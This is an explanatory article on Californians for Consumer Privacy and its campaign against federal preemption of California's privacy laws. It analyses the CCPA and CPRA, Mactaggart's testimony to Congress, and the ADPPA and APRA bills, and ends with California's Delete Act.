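# Californians for Consumer Privacy and federal preemption of California privacy law

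## The group, California's privacy law and the case against preemption

Californians for Consumer Privacy is the campaign group behind the two laws that govern how companies handle Californians' personal data. Alastair Mactaggart, a real estate developer from the San Francisco Bay Area, founded the group, paid for its first campaign and chairs it. Since 2018 he and the group have also opposed repeated proposals in Congress for national privacy laws that would replace California's. The group wants Congress to set a national minimum and leave states free to go further.

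California's privacy law began as a ballot measure. Californians can put a proposed statute to the voters if enough of them sign a petition, and in early 2018 the group collected 629,000 signatures where it needed 366,000. Mactaggart's *CCPA Presentation to Senate Judiciary Committee* (2019) lists Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and AT&T among the companies on the opposing committee. According to The Intercept's *Big Tech Is Appealing to Congress* (2018), tech firms feared a policy that they could change only at the ballot, so they encouraged lawmakers to step in. Mactaggart struck a deal with a few legislators and withdrew the measure. The Legislature passed the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) without a dissenting vote, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it on June 28, 2018.

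The CCPA covers businesses with more than $25 million in annual revenue and companies that trade in large amounts of personal data. Californians can find out what such a business has collected about them, ask it to delete some of that data, and tell it to stop selling the data. Mactaggart described the terms of the deal in testimony that October, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing record, *Consumer Data Privacy* (2025). Consumers gained the right to see their actual data, rather than only the categories the measure had offered. In exchange, Mactaggart gave up most of the private right of action, the right of individuals to sue. The measure would have let people sue over nearly any violation, but the CCPA let them sue only over data breaches and left the state attorney general to enforce the rest.

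Business groups complained about how quickly California enacted the law. CalChamber Alert's *Closer Look at Privacy Law* (2018), from the California Chamber of Commerce, pointed out that Brown signed the bill less than a week after its language became public. Mactaggart told the senators that the drafting had taken years, though he acknowledged that the Legislature had rushed the final passage.

The deal also left the new law vulnerable, since the Legislature can amend its own statutes at any time. In 2020 the group returned to the ballot with Proposition 24, the California Privacy Rights Act (CPRA). About 9.4 million people voted for it, a number Mactaggart later cited in arguing against preemption, according to IAPP's *CPPA takes aim at dismantling American Data Privacy and Protection Act's preemption*. The CPRA amended the CCPA, which kept its name, and added rights to correct personal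 data and to limit the use of sensitive data. It also created the California Privacy Protection Agency (lately called CalPrivacy), whose mandate includes making rules on automated decisions. Mactaggart later joined the agency's board, but he made his 2018 and 2019 statements to Congress as chair of the group, before the agency existed.

### Preemption and the one-way ratchet

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal statute prevails over state law, and how much state law it displaces depends mostly on its wording. Suppose a federal act gave companies 45 days to answer a customer who asks for her data. If the act were a floor, meaning a minimum level of protection, California could require an answer within 30 days. If it were a ceiling, the 30-day rule would be void, even though a company could obey both laws by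 answering within 30 days. Even a floor displaces any state rule that a company could not follow without breaking the federal one.

Congress has the power to preempt state privacy laws. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Preemption and Privacy Law* (2025), it has mostly declined to do so and has legislated sector by sector, for health, finance and children's data. That left room for California, which passed the country's first data breach notification law in 2002, as CalPrivacy (2026) noted in a letter to Congress.

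The CPRA contains a safeguard that the group calls the "One-Way Ratchet". Under California's constitution, the Legislature can amend a statute passed by voters only if the voters approve the change or the statute itself permits it. The CPRA lets a simple majority of each house amend it, but only with changes that further its privacy purposes. Any other amendment needs voter approval, as Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, wrote in a letter to the House Speaker. If the Legislature passed a weakening amendment without that approval, a court could strike it down.

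The ratchet limits the California Legislature but does not bind Congress, because federal law overrides state constitutions as well as state statutes. A federal ceiling on privacy protections could make the CPRA unenforceable without changing its text, and could also void later improvements by the Legislature. Consumer Watchdog (2022) accordingly called Washington the most serious threat to Californians' privacy rights, which seems a fair assessment of the law's weakness. Companies that want relief from the substance of the CCPA are now unlikely to get it from the Legislature, but they can still get it from Congress.

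Industry turned to Congress before the ratchet existed. At a Senate hearing in September 2018, executives from Amazon, Google, Apple, Twitter, AT&T and Charter endorsed a federal privacy standard that, according to The Intercept, would preempt state laws. In *California Was on Everyone's Mind at Congressional Data Privacy Hearings. Here's Why* (Abril, 2019), Peter Blenkinsop, a partner at a law firm, said he had no doubt that industry mainly wanted to fix what it disliked in California's law and to have one set of rules.

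### Mactaggart's case to Congress

Mactaggart testified to the Senate Commerce Committee in October 2018 and the Senate Judiciary Committee in March 2019. He made his fullest argument in written answers to senators after the second hearing. The Judiciary Committee published these answers as *Questions for the Record from Senator Lindsey O. Graham* (2019).

Mactaggart's main example was the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which he wrote lets police obtain any email more than 180 days old from an internet provider without a warrant. In 1986 people thought of old email, like old paper mail, as something the owner no longer wanted. The House passed a fix in 2016 and again in 2017, but it stalled in the Senate both times. Mactaggart argued that if Congress could not fix such an obvious mistake in three decades, a preemptive privacy law and any errors in it might "sit like a blanket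 on the area of privacy legislation" for just as long.

The example is good evidence that Congress is slow, though it overstates the practical danger a little. A federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* in 2010 that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for the contents of email. It is also an odd example of preemption, because the 1986 law allows stricter state laws. Senator Cory Booker's questions to Mactaggart included a list of federal privacy statutes that do so, and the 1986 act came first. California passed a stricter law in 2015, requiring state and local police to get a warrant. The episode therefore supports Mactaggart, but for a different reason from the one he gave. Congress did not update its law, and California could act because the federal law had not preempted stricter state laws.

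A federal law can also keep up with technology without Congress amending it, if an agency can write rules under it. Laura Moy of Georgetown Law, who testified beside Mactaggart in 2018 and also favored a floor, cited the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal privacy enforcer, widened that law's definition of personal information by rule in 2012, and Moy considered the act fairly flexible. Mactaggart also wanted the FTC to have rulemaking power, but he doubted that it would ever have the staff to use it.

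Mactaggart wrote that the FTC had about 40 privacy professionals for a country of more than 300 million people. Nuala O'Connor of the Center for Democracy & Technology put the number at 60 at the 2018 hearing. He argued that the agency would need hundreds more lawyers to enforce a national law alone, which he thought was politically out of reach. State officials, he argued, would take up smaller and regional cases that a federal agency passes over, and would keep working when a new administration lost interest, as he thought had happened at the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

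This is a strong argument for letting states enforce privacy law. It is a weaker argument for letting them write their own rules, because Congress could pass a single national standard and authorize every state attorney general to sue under it. Mactaggart also asked for state enforcement, and wanted to give large cities and counties the same power. The argument about congressional delay bears most directly on whether states should be able to pass stronger laws.

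### The cost of many state laws

Industry's main reply is that complying with many different state laws would be costly. Data crosses state lines, so a company with customers in every state might have to track fifty sets of definitions, deadlines and consumer rights. The Chamber of Commerce called a federal law preferable to a piecemeal approach, and the R Street Institute (2019), a free-market think tank, told the Judiciary Committee that only Congress could establish a uniform national framework. Tom Lee of the mapping company Mapbox warned at the March hearing that a jumble of state laws could produce loopholes and errors, according to *Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing on GDPR and CCPA* (2019), a summary by SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association.

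Some people who made the argument did not want weaker rules. O'Connor preferred one standard because consumers would know the rules whatever company they dealt with, but she opposed weakening existing laws and thought it was too early to talk about preemption. Inside Privacy's *Republicans, Democrats Offer Different Views on Preemption During Senate Privacy Hearing* (2019) reported that Senator Roger Wicker, the Republican who then chaired the Commerce Committee, said a preemptive law need not be a weaker one.

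Mactaggart, answering as a businessman, wrote that minimum wages, building codes and medical licensing already differ by state, and that retailers manage to collect sales taxes that vary by county and city. His best example was the laws requiring companies to tell people about data breaches. Congress never passed a general one, so all 50 states passed their own, and "last I checked, Amazon was delivering goods in all 50 states". He also did not expect a flood of new statutes. He thought many states would copy the larger ones, and businesses would adjust once and move on. He conceded that a single law would be more convenient, but did not think convenience should outweigh people's privacy rights.

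Some of these comparisons are weak. An architect follows the code of the one state where the building stands, while a website serves every state at once. Sales tax and breach notification laws are closer comparisons, since they also depend on where the customer is. But fifty privacy laws would probably cost companies more than fifty breach laws do, because a privacy law affects how a company designs its products every day, while a breach law applies only when data leaks.

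Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Arizona, told the March hearing that the cost of complying with a different law in every state would be "overwhelming", according to SIFMA's account, and that companies would end up following the strictest one. Mactaggart had predicted a similar outcome, but welcomed it. In *What I’ll tell Congress about CA’s new privacy law*, a CalMatters article he wrote before his 2018 testimony, he argued that a company could not tell New Yorkers or Texans that the rights Californians had were unavailable to them.

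If they are right, much of the fifty-law problem goes away, because companies would in practice follow one standard. The complaint then becomes that the standard is too strict, and that California's voters are setting it for people in other states who never voted on it. That objection is serious, but it is separate from the cost of complying with many different laws. The cost argument still holds where state laws differ in kind and none is the strictest. For example, one state might require consent before a company collects data while another, like California, lets people opt out of its sale.

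### Did Mactaggart accept preemption in 2019?

Accounts of the March 2019 hearing seem to contradict Mactaggart's written answers. According to SIFMA's summary, the witnesses on his panel agreed that a federal law should preempt state laws, and Mactaggart and Lee added that the CCPA's protections should then be the minimum. A client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, *Senate Judiciary Committee Holds Hearing on GDPR and CCPA* (2019), lists Mactaggart among four witnesses who favored preemption on that condition. But when Booker asked whether a federal law should preempt state privacy laws, Mactaggart wrote "absolutely not". He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that preemption was not appropriate for privacy at all.

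Mactaggart's written answers are better evidence of his position than either summary because they are his own words. Neither summary quotes what he said aloud on the point, and they differ about at least one other witness. In WilmerHale's version, Gabriel Weinberg, head of the search company DuckDuckGo, agreed only in theory and would not commit without seeing the wording.

The word "floor" may explain part of the gap. "The CCPA should be a floor" could mean that the federal law must be at least as strong as the CCPA but may then replace all state laws, or that states stay free to exceed the federal law. At the same hearing, Senator Dianne Feinstein pledged to oppose any federal bill that weakened the California standard, which fits either reading. The digital rights group EFF welcomed her pledge. In his prepared statement, *Testimony of Alastair Mactaggart* (2019), Mactaggart promised to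 work for a bill with "at least the same protections for Californians", which also fits either reading. A strong preemptive law could meet that standard, but not the one in his written answers.

After the 2018 hearing, Senator Catherine Cortez Masto had asked whether he would support preemption under any circumstances, and he did not entirely rule it out. His reply, in the Senate Commerce Committee's record, starts from the usual position that federal law should be a floor and not a ceiling. It ends by describing a "fabulous, effective, robust" federal law with local enforcement, guaranteed funding for the regulator, rules that could change with the times and protection from politics, which he wrote "could be a good thing for the country". He never says there that such a law could preempt California's, but the senator had asked about preemption, and his conditions closely match his own worries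 about delay and staffing. His 2019 answers do not suggest that he would accept preemption under any conditions.

### Are the federal precedents floors?

Mactaggart also argued from precedent. He told the senators in 2019 that two federal privacy laws already set minimum standards that states can exceed: the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), for medical records, and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA), for financial data. Technology companies said their industry was different, yet banks and hospitals continued to operate in California under stricter state rules. Californians for Consumer Privacy (2022) added a third statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), in its analysis of a federal bill and called preemption a departure from "national precedent". Kemp (2022) cited the same three laws in *Big Tech Wolf in Sheep’s Clothing*. Tom Kemp later became the agency's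 executive director.

Mactaggart's two original examples are accurate. The GLBA expressly preserves state laws that give consumers greater protection, and the HIPAA rules do the same for more stringent state rules on medical privacy. But the GLBA's floor may not last. PYMNTS, a trade publication, reported in 2026 on proposed amendments that could override California's financial privacy rules and on the agency's letter opposing them.

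The FCRA belongs on the list only with a large qualification. Its preemption section, 15 U.S.C. 1681t, starts as a floor, preserving state laws that are consistent with the act. It then bars states from imposing any requirement on certain subjects, apart from a few older state laws that Congress exempted. These subjects include the contents of credit reports, the duties of companies that supply data to credit bureaus, and the exchange of information among corporate affiliates. Congress added these clauses in 1996 with an expiry date and made them permanent in 2003.

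California's Financial Information Privacy Act of 2003 let customers stop a bank from sharing their information with its affiliates. The GLBA allows stricter state rules like this one, but banking associations sued under the FCRA. In *American Bankers Association v. Gould* (2005), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the FCRA's affiliate clause preempted the California provision for the kind of information used in credit reports. A lower court then struck down the whole affiliate provision, but the Ninth Circuit reversed in *American Bankers Association v. Lockyer* (2008) and let it stand for other information. The group would later cite the FCRA as a floor, even though it had preempted part of California's rule.

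The history of spam regulation counts more clearly against the group. In 2003 California passed a law against unsolicited commercial email, and later that year Congress enacted the CAN-SPAM Act, which overrode state laws regulating such email except where they prohibit falsehood or deception. Jay Cline of the consultancy PwC told Abril that the fight over the CCPA paralleled this episode, in which a much looser federal law that business supported followed a strict California one.

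Booker had raised most of these points with Mactaggart in 2019. In his question, he named the FCRA amendments, CAN-SPAM and the children's privacy act as laws with preemption provisions, and said that such provisions had become more common since the 1990s. He also called them "the exception rather than the rule" and listed eight federal privacy statutes that leave stricter state protections in place. In 2022, the group could have defended the more modest claim that most federal privacy laws are floors, though Congress has departed from that pattern several times, twice preempting California law.

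Booker drew a different lesson from the FCRA. In exchange for its preemption clauses, consumers had received benefits such as free annual credit reports and remedies for identity theft, so he suggested that the debate should start from "Preemption in exchange for what?" Mactaggart replied that he saw no justification for preemption because he did not believe that differing state privacy laws restrained trade.

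## The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022

In June 2022 four House members, two from each party, introduced the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), H.R. 8152. Frank Pallone, the Democrat who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, its senior Republican, led the sponsors. The bill would have preempted California privacy law, which Californians for Consumer Privacy had been warning about since 2018. Earlier bills had stalled over whether to preempt state laws and whether to let individuals sue. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022) reported that some commentators saw novel compromises on both questions. Roughly, Democrats accepted preemption and Republicans accepted a right to sue.

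Whereas the CCPA mostly lets companies sell data until a customer objects, the ADPPA would have limited companies from the start to the data they reasonably needed to provide what a customer had asked for, or to serve one of 17 listed purposes. It would have set stricter rules for sensitive data such as health information, precise location and browsing history across websites, and companies would usually have needed a person's consent to pass such data to anyone else. It would also have banned discriminatory uses of data. The full text is in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), the report that accompanied the bill to the House.

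### What section 404 would have displaced

Section 404 barred states from adopting or keeping any law "covered by the provisions of this Act", so states could not set stricter rules on the matters it covered. The section listed 19 kinds of state law that would survive, including civil rights laws, data breach notification laws and laws on medical records. The only CCPA provision on the list was section 1798.150 of the California Civil Code, which lets people sue for $100 to $750 each, without proving harm, when their data leaks because a company neglected security.

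Californians for Consumer Privacy wrote in its main analysis of the bill that it would preempt everything else in the CPRA. Mahoney (2022) wrote in *Analysis and Recommended Agency Position on Federal Legislation, H.R. 8152*, a memo for the state privacy agency's board, that it would preempt "nearly all" of the law. That is the safer description, because the ADPPA did not cover employee data and let states keep their laws on employee privacy, so the CCPA's rights for workers, due to start in 2023, would probably have survived. However, the bill preserved section 1798.150 only as it stood in November 2020, and the group pointed out that this would have undone California's later addition of genetic data to the section.

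The bill fully preserved Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which restricts companies' use of fingerprints and face scans. With evident sarcasm, the group called it a coincidence that Jan Schakowsky of Illinois chaired the subcommittee in charge of the bill. Her position may explain the exemption, but the group offered no further evidence, and the committee's commentary on section 404 lists the Illinois law without giving a reason. Whatever the reason, it was fair for the group to ask why Congress should spare one state's law and not another's.

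Section 404 also displaced state laws covered by any rule issued under the act. The group warned that a future FTC could override state protections against technologies not yet invented. The risk was real but narrower than the group suggested, because the FTC could write rules only where the act authorized them, such as to add new kinds of sensitive data to the act's list.

### The group's objections against the text

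The group's best objection was that the bill would override a state privacy law that California's legislature could strengthen but not weaken. Congress could have weakened the federal replacement by an ordinary vote. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington advocacy group that supported the bill, also rated California's law stronger on this point.

Several of the other objections look weaker beside the clauses they cite. Section 2(9) excluded companies that handle data for a government, insofar as they act as its service provider. The group's example was a phone company that sells customers' locations to a government agency. But the bill defined a service provider as a company working on a government's behalf and at its direction, and a phone company selling its own customers' records meets neither condition. The ADPPA would have covered that company, and section 102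 would generally have required each customer's consent to the sale, whereas California's law only lets customers opt out.

The exclusion did matter for a contractor that runs a license plate database for a police department, for example, because people could not have used the ADPPA to make that contractor show or delete their data. The group argued that they could do so under California law. The CPRA defines service providers as companies that serve businesses, so the group reasoned that a company serving a government must itself be a business. This reading of the statute is reasonable, but the state attorney general's 2020 regulations treated companies serving governments as service providers too, so it is unclear whether Californians had the right the group feared losing.

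The group also objected to the word "may" in the bill's definition of covered data, which ended with the provision that such data "may include derived data and unique persistent identifiers", such as the advertising ID on a phone. The group took this to mean that companies could decide whether to include them. But the same sentence first defined covered data as any information reasonably linkable to a person, or to a device linkable to a person. An advertising ID normally meets that test whatever the company prefers. California's wording is clearer, but the group's reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the sentence.

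The group also objected that the ADPPA would let people see only the past 24 months of their data. California's law gives access to data going back to January 1, 2022, with no such cutoff, so by 2032 a Californian could see ten years of data under state law but, by the group's account, only two under the ADPPA. In its August reply to EPIC, the group said the limit also applied to correcting and deleting data, but the bill applied it only to access. The limit may have had little effect even on access, because Section 203 covered data that a company had "collected, processed, or transferred" in the past 24 months, and the bill defined processing to include storing. A company that still held a ten-year-old record outside its backups and archives would therefore have processed it within that period. But a court might have rejected a reading that made the limit nearly meaningless, so the group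 had reason to want it removed.

The group was right that the ADPPA gave the FTC no power to audit companies, while the CPRA created a chief privacy auditor for that purpose. The bill instead required the largest companies to audit themselves every two years and show the FTC the results on request, which is a weaker check than an audit by the regulator.

### Who would have enforced the act, and with what money

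In a September letter to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, the group wrongly claimed that the ADPPA would give all enforcement authority to the FTC. Section 402 let state attorneys general and state privacy authorities sue in federal court, and the bill named the California agency as one of those authorities. Section 404(b)(3) also let the agency enforce the federal act in the same manner as the CCPA, which might have preserved its power to audit. The agency would still have lost most of the state law it was created to enforce and its power to write rules under that law.

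The California Privacy Protection Agency's *H.R. 8152, The American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), a letter to House leaders dated August 15, acknowledged that the bill "purports" to let the agency enforce the federal act, but said the wording left "significant uncertainties". The letter did not list them, but several are apparent in the bill. Section 404(b)(3) cited the wrong section number for the CCPA. The agency can fine companies through its own hearings, but section 402 required lawsuits in federal court, and the bill did not explain how the two procedures would work together. Another clause preserved state actions under laws "preempted by this Act", which seems to contradict section 404. Congress could have fixed these problems with a few amendments.

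The group's complaint about money was harder to answer. Proposition 24 guarantees the agency $10 million a year, adjusted for inflation, and the Legislature cannot reduce it. The group put this at about $0.29 per Californian in 2022. For a country of about 333 million people, the same rate gives:

$0.29 × 333 million ≈ $97 million a year

The group therefore wrote that the FTC should get just under $100 million. Section 407 of the bill authorized "such sums as may be necessary" and left the amount to later spending bills. Federal laws often do this, so the lack of a figure did not mean the FTC would get nothing. The calculation is also only a rough guide, because investigating Google costs about the same whether a regulator acts for 40 million people or 333 million. But Congress could have cut the FTC's budget in any year, whereas California's Legislature cannot cut the agency's.

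### The dispute with EPIC

EPIC published a side-by-side comparison of the bill and California's law on July 28. On August 11, Californians for Consumer Privacy replied with a 19-page table that put its own ratings next to EPIC's. The two groups agreed more often than the tone of the reply suggests. Both rated the bill and California's law about equal on manipulative website design, registration of data brokers, and access for people with disabilities. Both rated California's law stronger on the ratchet and on privacy assessments, which companies must submit to the agency.

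They also agreed that California had better rules on charging people for privacy, though EPIC called the difference slight. California bans financial incentives that are "unjust, unreasonable, coercive, or usurious". The ADPPA had no equivalent, and section 104 expressly let a company change its prices or features for customers who asked it to delete their data. The group gave the hypothetical example of a search engine that charged such customers ten cents a search, which nothing in section 104 clearly prevented.

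EPIC rated the federal bill stronger on eight points, and Californians for Consumer Privacy conceded two of them outright. It called the ban on targeted advertising to minors "an excellent provision". It also said one of the best parts of the bill was the "Do Not Collect" mechanism, which would have let people tell every registered data broker to delete their data with a single request. California had nothing similar until it passed its own data broker deletion law in 2023.

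The group rated the two laws roughly equal on data minimization, meaning limits on how much data companies collect and use. It argued that the ADPPA listed targeted advertising as a permitted purpose and would give the advertising industry a federal license to track people. The bill did list it, but only for data that a company had already lawfully collected, and people could opt out. The bill also did not list advertising among the purposes for which companies could use sensitive data, and it counted a person's browsing across different websites as sensitive. EPIC's rating therefore seems right, because the ADPPA would have prohibited much of the tracking that worried the group, while California allows it until someone opts out.

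The group claimed that California was stronger on sensitive data as well. It correctly noted that the ADPPA's list of sensitive data left out sexual orientation, and that the bill's definition of precise location excluded locations worked out from camera images. Its other main example, a pregnancy app that shares users' data with Facebook to improve its product, does not support the claim, because the bill required consent before a company passed health data to a third party. The omissions were worth fixing, but EPIC was probably right about the overall comparison.

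EPIC also preferred the bill's civil rights section, which covered practices with a discriminatory effect as well as intentional discrimination. EPIC noted that California's general civil rights law for businesses covers only intentional discrimination. Californians for Consumer Privacy granted that the ADPPA was better on "traditional civil rights" but called the two laws equal overall, arguing that charging for privacy would hurt poorer racial groups most. That argument supports limiting financial incentives, but the bill's civil rights section would still have added to Californians' protections, since section 404 left state civil rights laws in place.

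The sharpest disagreement was over the right to sue. People could have sued under the ADPPA over much more than data breaches, including discrimination and refusals to delete data. The group called the federal right a "Private Right of Action in name only". Plaintiffs could have recovered only compensatory damages, which are hard to prove when the injury is a loss of privacy. They would also have had to notify the FTC and their state attorney general and wait up to 60 days. Smaller businesses would have had 45 days to fix the problem. The point about damages is strong, but the group was wrong that the FTC could block a lawsuit during the 60 days, since section 403 only let the agency intervene. Section 1798.150 would have survived, so Californians would have kept their fixed damages for data breaches and gained the federal right as well.

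### The supporters' case

The comparison with California was irrelevant to most Americans because their states had no comprehensive privacy law. The House committee counted five states with such laws in 2022: California, Virginia, Colorado, Utah and Connecticut, and more than four in five Americans lived elsewhere. The *One-Pager* (2022) from New America, a Washington think tank, called the ADPPA superior to California's law in both substance and scope, since it would protect the whole country.

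EPIC's Alan Butler and Caitriona Fitzgerald made the case more carefully. The Nexus of Privacy's *One out of six ain't good* quotes them as saying that the bill was stronger than California's law in several key areas and roughly equal in most others, and that they believed "minor amendments" could fix the rest. Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation* went further, asserting that few if any privacy experts outside California thought the state's law was stronger. It also noted that 48 civil rights and policy groups had written to Pelosi about the bill.

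EPIC and its allies were probably right about most of the substance, but minor amendments could not have restored the ratchet or the states' freedom to pass stronger laws. Californians for Consumer Privacy wrote that there was "much to like" in the ADPPA for many Americans and that it was sad to oppose it. It proposed making the same bill a floor, which would have given other Americans the new rights without taking anything from Californians. That was plainly better for privacy in principle, but the ADPPA's supporters doubted that Congress would pass it, and the committee's votes suggest they had good reason.

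### From the committee vote to Pelosi's statement

California's officials objected before the committee voted. On July 19, Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to Pallone, and Assembly Speaker Anthony Rendon wrote to Pelosi. The same day, California's Rob Bonta and nine other State Attorneys General (2022) asked congressional leaders to set a federal minimum that states could exceed. Illinois's attorney general signed, even though the bill exempted his state's biometric law from preemption. The letter's main example was Glow, a fertility app that HIPAA did not cover. California had sued Glow under its own medical privacy law. The case shows why stronger state laws are useful, though the ADPPA would have preserved state laws on medical information. The attorneys general also feared losing some of their power to investigate, because the bill barred them from basing a state consumer protection claim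 on a violation of the federal act.

When the committee met on July 20, Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, offered an amendment to let states pass stronger laws. It lost 48–8, and the committee then approved the bill 53–2. Bloomberg Government's *Landmark Tech Privacy Protection Bill Approved by House Panel* reported that no comprehensive privacy bill had advanced that far in the House before. Eshoo and Nanette Barragán, also of California, cast the only votes against the bill, according to Pepper's *House Committee Advances Bipartisan Federal Data Privacy Bill to Full Chamber*. Most of the members who had backed Eshoo's amendment evidently preferred a preemptive bill to none.

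The agency's board held a special meeting on July 28 and voted unanimously to oppose the ADPPA and any other bill that broadly preempted the CCPA. Mactaggart, not yet a board member, spoke as a member of the public, according to WilmerHale's *California Privacy Protection Agency Holds Special Meeting to Discuss the ADPPA* (2022). The board also voted to support a federal law that set a "true floor", the California Privacy Protection Agency (2022) announced when it sent its August letter to House leaders. A group of state senators had written to Pelosi on August 9.

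Pelosi, who represented San Francisco and controlled which bills reached the House floor, responded on September 1. She praised the committee's work but said that the ADPPA did not guarantee Californians the same essential protections as their existing laws. She also said that states must be able to respond to changes in technology. She attributed the objections to Newsom, the agency and other state leaders. She promised to keep working with Pallone on California's concerns and did not schedule a vote.

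The group sent its letter to Pelosi on September 6, five days after her statement, so the letter can at most have encouraged her to hold a position she had already taken. The group's earlier analysis and Mactaggart's appearance before the board may have had some influence on the statement, but Pelosi did not mention the group, and the officials she did mention had been objecting since July.

Californians for Consumer Privacy's *H.R. 8152, The American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), a letter that the nonprofit Privacy Rights Clearinghouse also signed, added an argument about abortion. In June the Supreme Court had ruled in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* that the Constitution does not protect a right to abortion. The letter argued that women who came to California for abortions could use the CPRA to shield their searches and locations from police in their home states,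 and that the ADPPA would end this protection by exempting government contractors.

This argument has a serious flaw, because the federal bill offered more to the travelers the letter described than California's law did. The CCPA gives rights only to California residents, so it gives none to a Texas woman who spends two days at a clinic in Los Angeles. The ADPPA would have covered her as a resident of the United States, and it treated her health data and precise location as sensitive.

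The letter was more convincing in its broader point that a ceiling would make it harder for states to respond to unforeseen events like *Dobbs*, which nobody drafting a federal privacy law in 2020 would have planned for. The group chose its examples poorly, because the ADPPA would probably have preempted neither the law limiting cooperation with immigration authorities nor the bill protecting abortion patients and providers from other states' civil suits. But it would have stopped California from strengthening its general consumer privacy law in response to such events.

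The House never voted on the ADPPA. The committee filed its report on December 30, 2022, and the bill died days later when that Congress ended, as LegiScan's *US HB8152* (2022) records. Pelosi's position was one obstacle. Another was that Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, had declined to support the bill because she considered its enforcement too weak. On February 28, 2023, as a new House prepared to take up privacy again, Newsom, Bonta and the agency sent Congress a joint letter opposing the ADPPA's preemption language and asking again for a federal floor that states could exceed.

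## The American Privacy Rights Act of 2024 and the SECURE Data Act of 2026

In October 2022, a month after the group wrote to Pelosi, Attorney General Rob Bonta appointed Mactaggart to the five-member board of the agency that Mactaggart's ballot measure had created. Bloomberg Law's *Mactaggart Joins California Privacy Protection Agency Board* (2022) cites a news release of October 11 and names Angela Sierra as the member he replaced. CalPrivacy's website still listed him as a board member in late July 2026.

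In a press release about the appointment, Californians for Consumer Privacy (2022) identified Mactaggart as its chair and quoted him calling the ADPPA one of the "real threats out there". This is the group's latest known statement on federal preemption. It has no known statement on either of the later bills, the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA) of 2024 and the SECURE Data Act of 2026.

The agency opposed both bills in letters to Congress, which its executive directors signed under the authority of the board's July 2022 vote. The letters therefore show the agency's position, not the group's. Mactaggart's comments at board meetings come closest to the group's view, but he made them as a public official.

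Tom Kemp, who became the agency's executive director in 2025, also worked on the CPRA campaign, as a full-time volunteer in 2020. He wrote against the ADPPA in 2022 and advised on California's Delete Act. With Mactaggart on the board and Kemp running the staff, the agency and the group unsurprisingly agree about preemption, and their agreement counts for less than agreement between two unconnected bodies would. But the board had voted unanimously against the ADPPA before either man joined the agency.

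### The American Privacy Rights Act

In April 2024 Cathy McMorris Rodgers, by then chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Maria Cantwell, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, released a draft of the APRA. Cantwell had not supported the ADPPA, so her sponsorship made the new bill look more likely to pass.

The preemption clause, like the ADPPA's, would have displaced any state law "covered by the provisions of" the federal act, with exceptions that included general consumer protection laws, civil rights laws, data breach notification laws and laws on the privacy of employees, students and patients. General privacy laws like the CCPA were not exempt. The April draft also dropped the exemptions for Illinois's biometric law and California's right to sue over data breaches, but it would have let residents of the two states sue under the federal act for similar fixed damages.

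On May 8 Bonta and 14 other attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose the bill's preemption of state law. Two days later the California Privacy Protection Agency's board discussed the bill (*Regular CPPA Board Meeting*, 2024). Maureen Mahoney, who runs the agency's legislative work, told the board that the draft would preempt nearly every provision of the CCPA. Mactaggart said that the bill had seemed "pretty good" on a first reading, but that its exceptions would significantly weaken California's standards. "It's sort of the wolf in sheep's clothing here," he said, echoing the title of Kemp's 2022 article against the ADPPA. He planned to send a memo to "some people in DC", but did not say whether he would write it for the agency, the group or himself.

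Mactaggart did not name the exceptions he had in mind. Ashkan Soltani, then executive director of the California Privacy Protection Agency, described one in the agency's letter of June 26, 2024, *H.R. 8818, The American Privacy Rights Act of 2024*. The APRA did not cover inferences that a company drew from public information unless they revealed something on the bill's list of sensitive data, which did not include sexual orientation. If a company inferred from a man's public posts and address that he was gay, it would not have had to show him the inference, correct it or delete it. California's attorney general had concluded in 2022 that the CCPA covers such inferences.

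This was a real gap, and Congress could have closed most of it by adding sexual orientation to the list. California could not have closed it once the federal act took effect, which is why the group and the agency cared more about the federal ceiling on state law than about any single definition. But EPIC's 2022 reply could also be made to Mactaggart's claim that California had "much stronger protections." Like the ADPPA, the APRA limited from the start what companies could do with data, and it let people sue over more than data breaches.

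The House committee planned to vote on the bill on June 27, the day after Soltani's letter, but canceled the meeting shortly before it was due to start. House Republican leaders opposed the bill, and civil rights groups had turned against it after the sponsors removed its civil rights section. The bill died when that Congress ended in January 2025. California's objections probably mattered less than in 2022, when the Speaker came from San Francisco. The Republican leaders who stopped the APRA had their own objections, including to the right to sue.

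### The Delete Act

In 2022 the group had praised the ADPPA because it would have let people send a single deletion request to all registered data brokers, which California law did not yet provide for. Data brokers sell information about people they have no direct relationship with, so most people do not know which brokers to contact. California passed its own version, the Delete Act, in October 2023.

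The act required the agency to build a deletion system, which opened in January 2026. Californians prove that they live in the state and enter details such as their email address, phone number and zip code. From August 1, 2026, registered brokers had to check the system at least every 45 days and delete the data they held on people listed there. A broker that cannot verify a request must still stop selling or sharing that person's data. Kemp told the board on May 1 that 285,000 people had signed up, according to a transcript published by the California Privacy Protection Agency (2026). That is less than one percent of the state's population, though brokers had not yet begun deleting anything. More than 575 brokers had registered, but board member Drew Liebert recalled the agency's belief that many thousands exist. Requests do not reach brokers that fail to register.

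Soltani wrote in his 2024 letter that California "likely never could have adopted" the Delete Act if Congress had passed the ADPPA. He was probably right, because the ADPPA covered data brokers and would have barred a separate state system. But it would also have given all Americans, including Californians, a federal deletion system. The idea appeared in a federal bill before California enacted it. The Delete Act is therefore better evidence that states act when Congress does not than that states think of better protections.

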